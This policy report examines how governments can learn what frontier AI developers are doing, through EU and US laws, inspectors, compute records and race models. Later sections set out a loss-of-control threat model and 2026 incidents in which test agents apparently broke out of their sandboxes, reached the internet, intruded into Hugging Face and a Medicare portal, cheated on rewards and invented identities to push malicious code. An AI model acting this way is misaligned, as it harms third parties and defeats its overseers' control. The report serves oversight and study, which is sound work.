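The European Union's AI Act lets officials require information from developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The documentation must cover the compute and energy used in training. Each request includes a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers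 are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission, or experts it appoints, to evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.

The American state laws mostly fix in advance what a company must send, whereas the European Commission can follow up on an evasive answer. It can also ask two companies the same question and compare their answers, or test a model to check whether its documentation is accurate. But officials have to know what to ask about, because a company that answers truthfully about one model has no reason to volunteer that another exists.

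### The FRONTIER Act

A statute would settle whether American companies have a federal duty to report. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Licensed private auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and that companies that failed to comply would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

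The draft was then split into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety rules. It keeps the reports, risk plans and independent audits, and scales the duties to the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

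The main dispute is over state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, and Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it displaced only weaker state laws and required more incident reporting. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If the two chambers do not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

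### Inspectors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

The methods described so far rely on documents that companies write and submit. An inspector with a legal right to enter can compare those documents with computer logs and interview the people who wrote them. An inspection shows conditions only on the day of the visit, and a company with notice can prepare for it. Unannounced visits make preparation harder, as does letting inspectors choose whom to interview.

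American policy currently leans towards private auditors. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether developers have kept the September accord, which commits them to work with such auditors. The accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so boards might keep an alarming finding to themselves.

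An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and staff. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants. Embedded evaluators can observe the progress of automated research more directly than any other channel allows, because someone who is there every week can see a new model go into internal use, notice that staff have stopped reading an agent's work before accepting it, and hear about near-misses.

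A company decides which projects an evaluator working inside it may enter, unless a law or contract sets the terms of access. A written record of every refused request helps with this problem. Evaluators also depend on their colleagues' goodwill and may come to see things their way, so it helps to rotate them. The most important safeguard is the right to report to a government without the company's consent, because an evaluator without that right may improve the company's safety work but gives the government no information.

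Employees can also give governments inside information. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who warn the authorities of catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem may not be protected. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

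Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has chosen to hide, including the existence of a model that officials had not thought to ask about. They are also unpredictable. Many hold shares in the company, and someone who has seen one alarming test may not know how colleagues dealt with it. A disclosure helps investigators when it identifies a model, a document and a date, because officials can then formally demand the relevant records. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September wrote that AI's builders earnestly believe it could kill everyone. His statement told the public about opinions inside the company but gave officials no specific records to request.

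### Evidence from outside the company

Compute records depend less on a developer's candour, because chip makers, cloud providers and electricity companies keep their own. Total training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the running time. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second, performs 4 × 10^19 calculations per second if it achieves 40% of its full speed. At that rate, it passes the threshold of 10^26 calculations in California and New York after about 29 days. If the centre's electricity use shows three months of continuous work, the company would have to explain a claim that it trained nothing above the threshold.

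The explanation may be innocent, because the same chips can serve customers, run small experiments or train one large model, and power bills look similar in each case. Sales records are even weaker evidence, because they show only a chip's first destination. US officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was smuggling restricted Nvidia chips. Lau and colleagues report that in November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their Nvidia chips.

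Intelligence agencies are a government's main source of information on developers outside the reach of its own and its allies' laws. Spies may learn about a foreign training run or a planned theft, but their information is incomplete, and a rival's staff may exaggerate their progress to their superiors. If a foreign company publishes its model's weights, testers can check the intelligence against the model. An amendment filed with the US House Rules Committee would create a Pentagon cell to continuously monitor the progress of China and other adversaries in advanced AI. Most democracies restrict spying on their own companies, for good reason, so intelligence gathering should not be a substitute for domestic disclosure laws.

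Some of this information is also useful to developers. War on the Rocks describes proposals for a single federal point of contact for information on AI risks, and for sharing national-security intelligence with frontier developers. A company that knows which group is trying to steal its model weights has a reason to report suspicious activity to the government in return.

### A model that never leaves the company

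Many of the mechanisms governments now use to obtain information from developers take effect only after a model is released or an accident occurs. They would not apply to a company that trained a model capable of breaking into well-defended networks and used it only internally, to write code and help design the next model, as long as no accident occurred.

| Regime | Would the government learn of the model? |
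|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Only if the developer volunteers it |
| Federal incident reporting | Only after an incident that the developer notices and reports |
| California, SB 53 | Probably, through regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not as such: the company publishes its general rules for internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Perhaps, if the annual audit covers internal use |
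| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless the model supports a product on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan is rewriting it | Probably, because the model helps to build other models |

California has the best arrangement. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. However, the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The office would learn that the model existed but would have trouble judging whether the company had underestimated its risks.

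In the EU, a developer's duty to provide information about a model depends on what counts as placing it on the market. The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company supplies in the EU, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer whose model only does research would have good grounds to refuse questions about it. The refusal would be harder to defend if the model also wrote or ran part of a product sold in the EU.

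Even a compulsory pre-release review would miss this model, because the developer does not plan to release it. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) criticized the White House's focus on public products for this reason, citing a METR finding that developers' internal models plausibly had the "means, motive and opportunity" to run without human knowledge or permission. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends requiring developers to disclose certain severe risks to the government, particularly those from internal use. Biden's order would have given the government notice of the training run before it started, if the company had complied.

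An embedded evaluator or a whistleblower could reveal an unreleased model, and compute records might show a large training run with no matching product. A government that wants to know about such models needs at least one reporting duty that begins with training or internal use. The simplest would require a company to send a short notice, with test results attached, when it starts using a model above a set capability level internally.

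### Secrecy, leaks and small firms

Developers have sound reasons to limit what they hand over. Their training methods are valuable to competitors, and officials sometimes leave government to work for one. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that the June order treats protecting intellectual property as a national security aim. California's SB 53 also keeps incident reports out of the state's public-records system. But trade secrecy is a much better argument against publication than against confidential reports, because regulators rarely need details of the training methods to establish that a model can attack a power grid.

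Leaks are more serious when the state holds the weights, since each extra copy is another target. For most tests, the agency can avoid this risk by working on an isolated machine at the developer's premises and taking away only the results. Incident reports carry a smaller risk of the same kind, because a description of how an agent broke out of its test environment may help someone repeat the escape. Officials can receive the report, including the cause, immediately, and the public can receive it after the flaw is fixed.

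Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* states that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, though this news item on a software vendor's site is thin evidence by itself. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an inadvertent mistake to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. Such protection works if it covers prompt and honest reports, but extending it to recklessness would give companies less reason to prevent incidents.

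Small firms worry both that oversight will cost them too much and that they will be left out of it. A hypothetical $2 million audit would use 0.4% of revenue at the $500 million threshold, but 10% at a firm with $20 million in revenue. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably stay outside the June framework, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays the worry that officials may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Because the order lets officials help choose the partners who receive early access, a Cato Institute analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* feared that the administration could use it against companies it was in conflict with.

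Publishing the criteria would address much of the second complaint with almost no loss of security, because the test questions could stay classified. It makes sense to consider the costs of notices and audits separately. A company that has trained a frontier model has already spent far more than a notice would cost, whatever its revenue, and a dangerous model is no safer because a small firm owns it. Audits every six months are a heavier burden, and a government can reserve them for the few developers with the most advanced models.

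## What drives the developers

Even with good reporting rules, officials often have to predict what a developer will do, such as whether it will report an incident that nobody else noticed, or whether it will keep a safety promise or rewrite it once a rival catches up. Four things influence these choices: the company's stated purpose, meaning the commitments in its charter and policies; the personal beliefs of its leaders and staff about AI; commercial incentive, meaning the money it stands to gain from a decision; and competitive pressure, meaning what it stands to lose if it holds back and its rivals don't. A monopolist would have the commercial incentive without the competitive pressure, so it could spend another six months on safety tests without losing customers.

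A forecast based on only one of these will often fail. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, which its stated purpose gave no reason to expect. That September, OpenAI shelved a new model, which no one would have predicted from revenue alone.

### Purpose and belief

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, identifies the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public benefit, but the law leaves them wide discretion. The law therefore allows Anthropic to put safety ahead of revenue but will rarely require it to.

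Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, more people die with every year of delay, which gives him a reason to hurry. Fear of less careful rivals is another reason. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders weren't taking their concerns seriously.

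In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why he wants Anthropic to lead. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for a company that is leading. But he weakens the case for leading by conceding that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead.

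Someone who sincerely holds these beliefs and someone who only wants to get rich would make most of the same decisions, since both would build the best model they could and sell it widely. Officials learn more about a company's motives from how it acts when safety costs it money.

### The commercial stakes

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), up 1,300% from a year earlier (The New Republic, *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the loss to accounting, because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares. He notes that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion.

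Anthropic's computing contracts give it a strong reason to keep growing. Its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year. The New Republic cites $475 billion in computing agreements over the next decade, most of which Anthropic can't cancel, while Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. Either way, Anthropic can probably absorb a delay of a few weeks, but a year without better products would be much harder to survive.

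Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. A listing gives a company more owners who want growth, but it also gives officials better evidence, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies also list dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list doesn't prove the directors are afraid. The business plan is more informative. As Mowshowitz reads it, the plan depends on AI that helps build its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could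 outpace safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competitive pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

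Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), where no team benefits from changing its safety level alone. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en) if µ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise.

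With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Information can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays there if each also learns the other's. This is an argument for companies to report their progress confidentially to governments instead of publishing it, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

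A simpler example with two firms and invented numbers shows the problem. The winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing, but neither earns anything if there is a disaster. Each firm has a 50% chance of winning if both are careful or both are fast, but a fast firm has an 80% chance of beating a careful one. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 18% if both are fast. A firm's expected earnings are 100 times its chance of winning times the chance of avoiding disaster.

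| Firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49 | 0.2 × 0.90 × 100 = 18 |
| Fast | 0.8 × 0.90 × 100 = 72 | 0.5 × 0.82 × 100 = 41 |

Each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 41 each, although they would get 49 each if both were careful. Going fast also makes a disaster nine times as likely.

If a disaster also costs each firm an amount L, for example through lawsuits or a ban on its products, then against a careful rival, care yields 49 − 0.02L and speed yields 72 − 0.10L. Care is better when 0.08L exceeds 23, or L exceeds about 288. Against a fast rival, care yields 18 − 0.10L and speed yields 41 − 0.18L, so the threshold is the same. The loss has to be nearly three times the prize, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A government could instead reduce the advantage of speed, for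 example with a waiting period that applies to everyone. If a fast firm beat a careful one less than about 54% of the time, care would be the better choice even without a penalty.

In the 2013 paper, only the winner's safety determines the risk. If that risk is 18% for a fast winner and 2% for a careful one, speed is still the better choice when L is zero, but the loss at which care becomes better now depends on what the rival does. Care is the best response to a careful rival when L is above about 130, and to a fast rival only when L is above about 669. Between those values, each firm does best by copying the other, so reliable evidence that a rival is being careful could keep both careful.

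Real competition is less stark than in the worked case. The runner-up in the AI market can still earn billions, and companies can watch each other and adjust. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers need some safety work to make their systems useful. Developers therefore lose less by being careful, but these factors don't encourage precautions that customers never notice, such as protecting model weights from spies.

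### What companies did under pressure

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

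In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the end of its pledge to pause to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the pledge before it had been tested.

The new commitments depend on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level are safe, it will match their safety, with delays if necessary. In other cases it promises only to consider a pause. The promise to match careful rivals goes further than the worked case without penalties predicts, because a firm in that case would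 exploit a careful rival. The promise fits the version in which each firm does best by copying the other, but it requires evidence about rivals' safety that companies seldom have.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask for an immediate pause (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety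 slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore good evidence that managers and staff see the same problem, but weak evidence of what they would sacrifice, since signing it required little of them.

OpenAI did stop some work on its own. Altman told Axios and other reporters that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An unreliable agent is also a bad product, so commercial caution may have influenced this decision as much as concern for the public.

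Amodei published his essay on 12 September, arguing that AI's growing role in building new AI and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind about slowing down. Of his three steps, he committed Anthropic only to admitting embedded evaluators. The other two were coordination among companies in democracies and then with the rest of the world. He noted that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. The leading sponsors of three state AI laws were less hesitant, and in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published that month, they urged developers to coordinate the pace of their work, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

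On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But he recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The gap between the two periods is roughly what the race model would predict for a company that favours care but doesn't want to be the only one taking it.

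The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and it kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts that Anthropic probably moved the training run, since a false prospectus would carry legal risk. It also records a larger sacrifice that Amodei has claimed. He said that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

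These pauses lasted weeks or a few months. They are evidence that companies sometimes slow down alone, but nobody has yet seen a frontier developer accept a delay that would clearly make it lose its place among the leaders.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described company safety commitments as early attempts, often vague and open to revision, and defended this approach as the fastest way to learn. On that view, a company that changes a commitment does not necessarily break it. This is difficult for governments because a company can use the same flexibility to remove a requirement just before it becomes inconvenient.

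A case from May 2025 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of increasingly strict safeguards, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company then released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 without the detailed warning tests it had promised for level 4. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old promise and that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4. Anyone who compared the versions could find the change, but the company's main list of revisions did not mention it.

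Wang, Huang and colleagues compared companies more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scoring 16 of them on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have good security that they don't describe publicly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean neglect.

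Embedded evaluators should help, but developers may not have fully kept this promise either. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. The September accord with the White House is also voluntary, so its value will likewise depend on how developers carry it out.

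### Lobbying and elections

Lobbying shows which rules a company will work to change. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Citing licensing records released in November 2026, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent had approval for 150,000 of them and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. By May Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the chips, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

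Amodei wants the opposite policy. He has asked Congress to pass three bills on chip exports, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers. Amodei's position also fits his stated fear of authoritarian governments, so it's impossible to tell from his lobbying on this issue which motive is stronger.

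Companies also disagree about state laws. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI regulation without replacing it with a federal law, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments that favours a single light federal framework over state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Officials who hear that "the industry" opposes a bill should therefore ask which companies do.

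Lobbying also changes with elections. After the Democrats' victory in November, Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers before its hearings in Congress. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, which gives candidates a reason to take a position on AI, whoever funds them.

### When a company asks for regulation

Readers' interpretations of Amodei's September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a sincere plan that didn't go nearly far enough, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

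The race model gives one reason to think developers are sincere when they ask for regulation. A firm that would get 49 if both sides are careful and 41 if they race benefits from a rule that binds both, and it can't get that result alone. Asking for regulation is therefore consistent with both fear and self-interest. Some of Amodei's requests would also expose Anthropic to costs. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and says that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic also recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance work. A company mainly interested in hurting small rivals would be unlikely to ask for any of this.

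Commercial self-interest is also a plausible motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that the person proposing to manage the pace runs the company that is winning. A rule that slows everyone equally can protect the leader from competitors who are catching up, and exempting small firms doesn't help a rival of similar size. Rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would also require the least change from Anthropic. In the summer, the company did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which compete with its own. Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban" on such models, though it did call for a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

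Both motives may be present in one company, or even in one person. The following evidence would show which matters more when they conflict:

- Private lobbying that matches the public essays would support sincerity. Legislators can check this by comparing the amendments a company's lobbyists send them with its published positions.
- A company that wants to protect its lead has less reason to favour a slowdown once it falls behind, while a sincere one should keep asking for the same rules.
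- If a company still supports a bill after legislators add a duty that falls mainly on its own products, burdening rivals is probably not its main aim.
- A costly delay that outsiders can verify is better evidence than an announcement. Anthropic could register the planned start of its next training run with a government agency and let embedded evaluators record the actual date.

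## Which risks to plan for and when to act

A government has limited staff and money and must choose which harms to prepare for. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a model that can break into networks. AISI's cyber tests start from a threat model, which describes how a hazard leads to damage. Likelihood is the chance that the damage occurs within a stated period, and severity is how bad it would be. A likelihood means little without the period, because an event with a 1% chance each year has almost a 10% chance over a decade. The same hazard can also carry different risks in different places. A model that breaks into weakly defended networks threatens a hospital with old software much more than a hospital that installs security fixes within a week.

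### Five kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and the operators can stop the system and correct the fault once they notice it. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

Concentration of power is the risk that a company, an agency or a small group uses AI to escape the checks that others place on it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others. This can happen without anyone breaking a law, and the group that escapes its checks may be the government itself.

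Dependence means that an economy or a public service relies so heavily on AI, or on one supplier, that its failure or withdrawal would do serious damage. British users experienced such a withdrawal in June, when an American order cut off Fable 5. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not accept a future in which the country "depends on technologies it cannot understand or control". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

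A government needs to distinguish these risks because they call for different remedies. Police can arrest someone who misuses a model, but an arrest won't stop an AI agent that attacks without being told to. Backup suppliers reduce the risk from dependence but do little to prevent misuse.

### A threat model for misuse

A biological attack makes a useful example because the damage could be very large and several public bodies could interrupt it.

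1. A small group decides to cause mass deaths with a disease. It has money but no trained biologist.
2. The group obtains a capable model by downloading open weights or getting past a closed model's safeguards.
3. The model takes the place of the missing expert by helping to plan the work and explain failures.
4. The group buys what it needs from commercial suppliers.
5. Someone in the group carries out the laboratory work successfully.
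6. The group releases the pathogen, which spreads faster than health services can contain it.

Suppose that such a group exists and that its chances of getting through steps 2 to 6, each given success at the step before, are 50%, 10%, 50%, 20% and 50%. Multiplied together, these invented figures give a chance of 0.25%, or one in 400. If a better model raises step 3 from 10% to 30%, the total triples to 0.75%. If suppliers then check their customers more carefully and step 4 falls from 50% to 10%, the total drops to 0.15%, below the original 0.25%. So a government can sometimes offset a new capability without changing the model or restricting access to it. It also has to watch how many groups try, because doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected number of successes.

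The 2025 trial with novices suggests that step 5 was still a serious barrier then. Step 6 favours the attacker. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

### A threat model for loss of control

No one in the following chain wants to do harm. Most of its steps appear in the argument by Chan and colleagues.

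1. A developer hands most of its AI research to agents, and its staff stop checking much of the work.
2. Training has given the agents an aim that differs from the developer's, such as a high test score by any means.
3. The agents act on that aim, and the company misses the signs or doesn't react to them.
4. The agents get past the barriers around their working environment, or they alter the training of the next model so that it has the same fault.
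5. Copies of the model run on computers outside the company and obtain the money and compute to continue.
6. The developer and the state try to shut the copies down and fail.
7. The copies go on acting against people's interests. The damage could range from disrupted networks to, at the extreme, human extinction.

The first four steps happen inside a company, where a government sees little unless the company reports them. Cloud providers and data centres have the best chance of noticing step 5. By step 6, the state needs emergency powers and a way to use them quickly.

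### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an unreleased research model with fewer safeguards than its public products. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. Those agents took limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

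Hugging Face detected the attack, told law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the attack a day later and went public on 21 July. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

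The Australian case began on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, though it had retrieved other non-public data. The company later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue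 agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

AISI's own incident occurred while it was comparing two cyber ranges, using 122 runs across seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

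| Incident | Who found it | When the affected state learned of it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | By 16 July, about five days after the first intrusion; OpenAI's role by 21 July | Limited private data and credentials taken |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, in a later review | After 83 days | Non-public data read, no evidence of access to patient records |
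| AISI's tests, July | AISI | Within about three days, as a state body ran the tests | None found |
| US visa applications, from May | Anthropic | In October | 20 incomplete applications |

Other cases are less well documented. In July, Anthropic published an investigation into three real-world incidents in its own cyber evaluations. In August, a second outside tester reported that leading models had tried to compromise third-party systems (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The two companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026). Most had caused no known harm outside the companies.

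In the Australian case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the report then took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. A 15-day reporting deadline like California's would have cut about two weeks from the three-month delay. Better monitoring would have helped more, because most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. Services Australia could have saved several days at no cost by giving developers a contact who answers immediately.

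### What the incidents show about larger dangers

The Hugging Face case reached step 4 of the loss-of-control chain. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the model for increasingly elaborate cheating, which fits step 2, and the overlooked signs from May may fit step 3. OpenAI's first attempt at correction also failed, as agents regained internet access through the affected system on 8 July, the same day OpenAI rebuilt it. This was arguably a limited loss of control, which lasted about two weeks until the company understood what was happening, stopped the runs and quarantined the model.

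There is no evidence that the model copied itself to outside computers or that the agents had hostile aims. Most already had the answer their test required, but they carried on because they misjudged how the test worked, and they gained no points by doing so. In one respect this is more worrying, because a difficult task and a badly designed reward are evidently enough to cause serious intrusions. But some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI found that its public product's normal settings could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer. Those settings would reduce the risk of each run, but a product that runs a hundred times as often could still produce about as many incidents.

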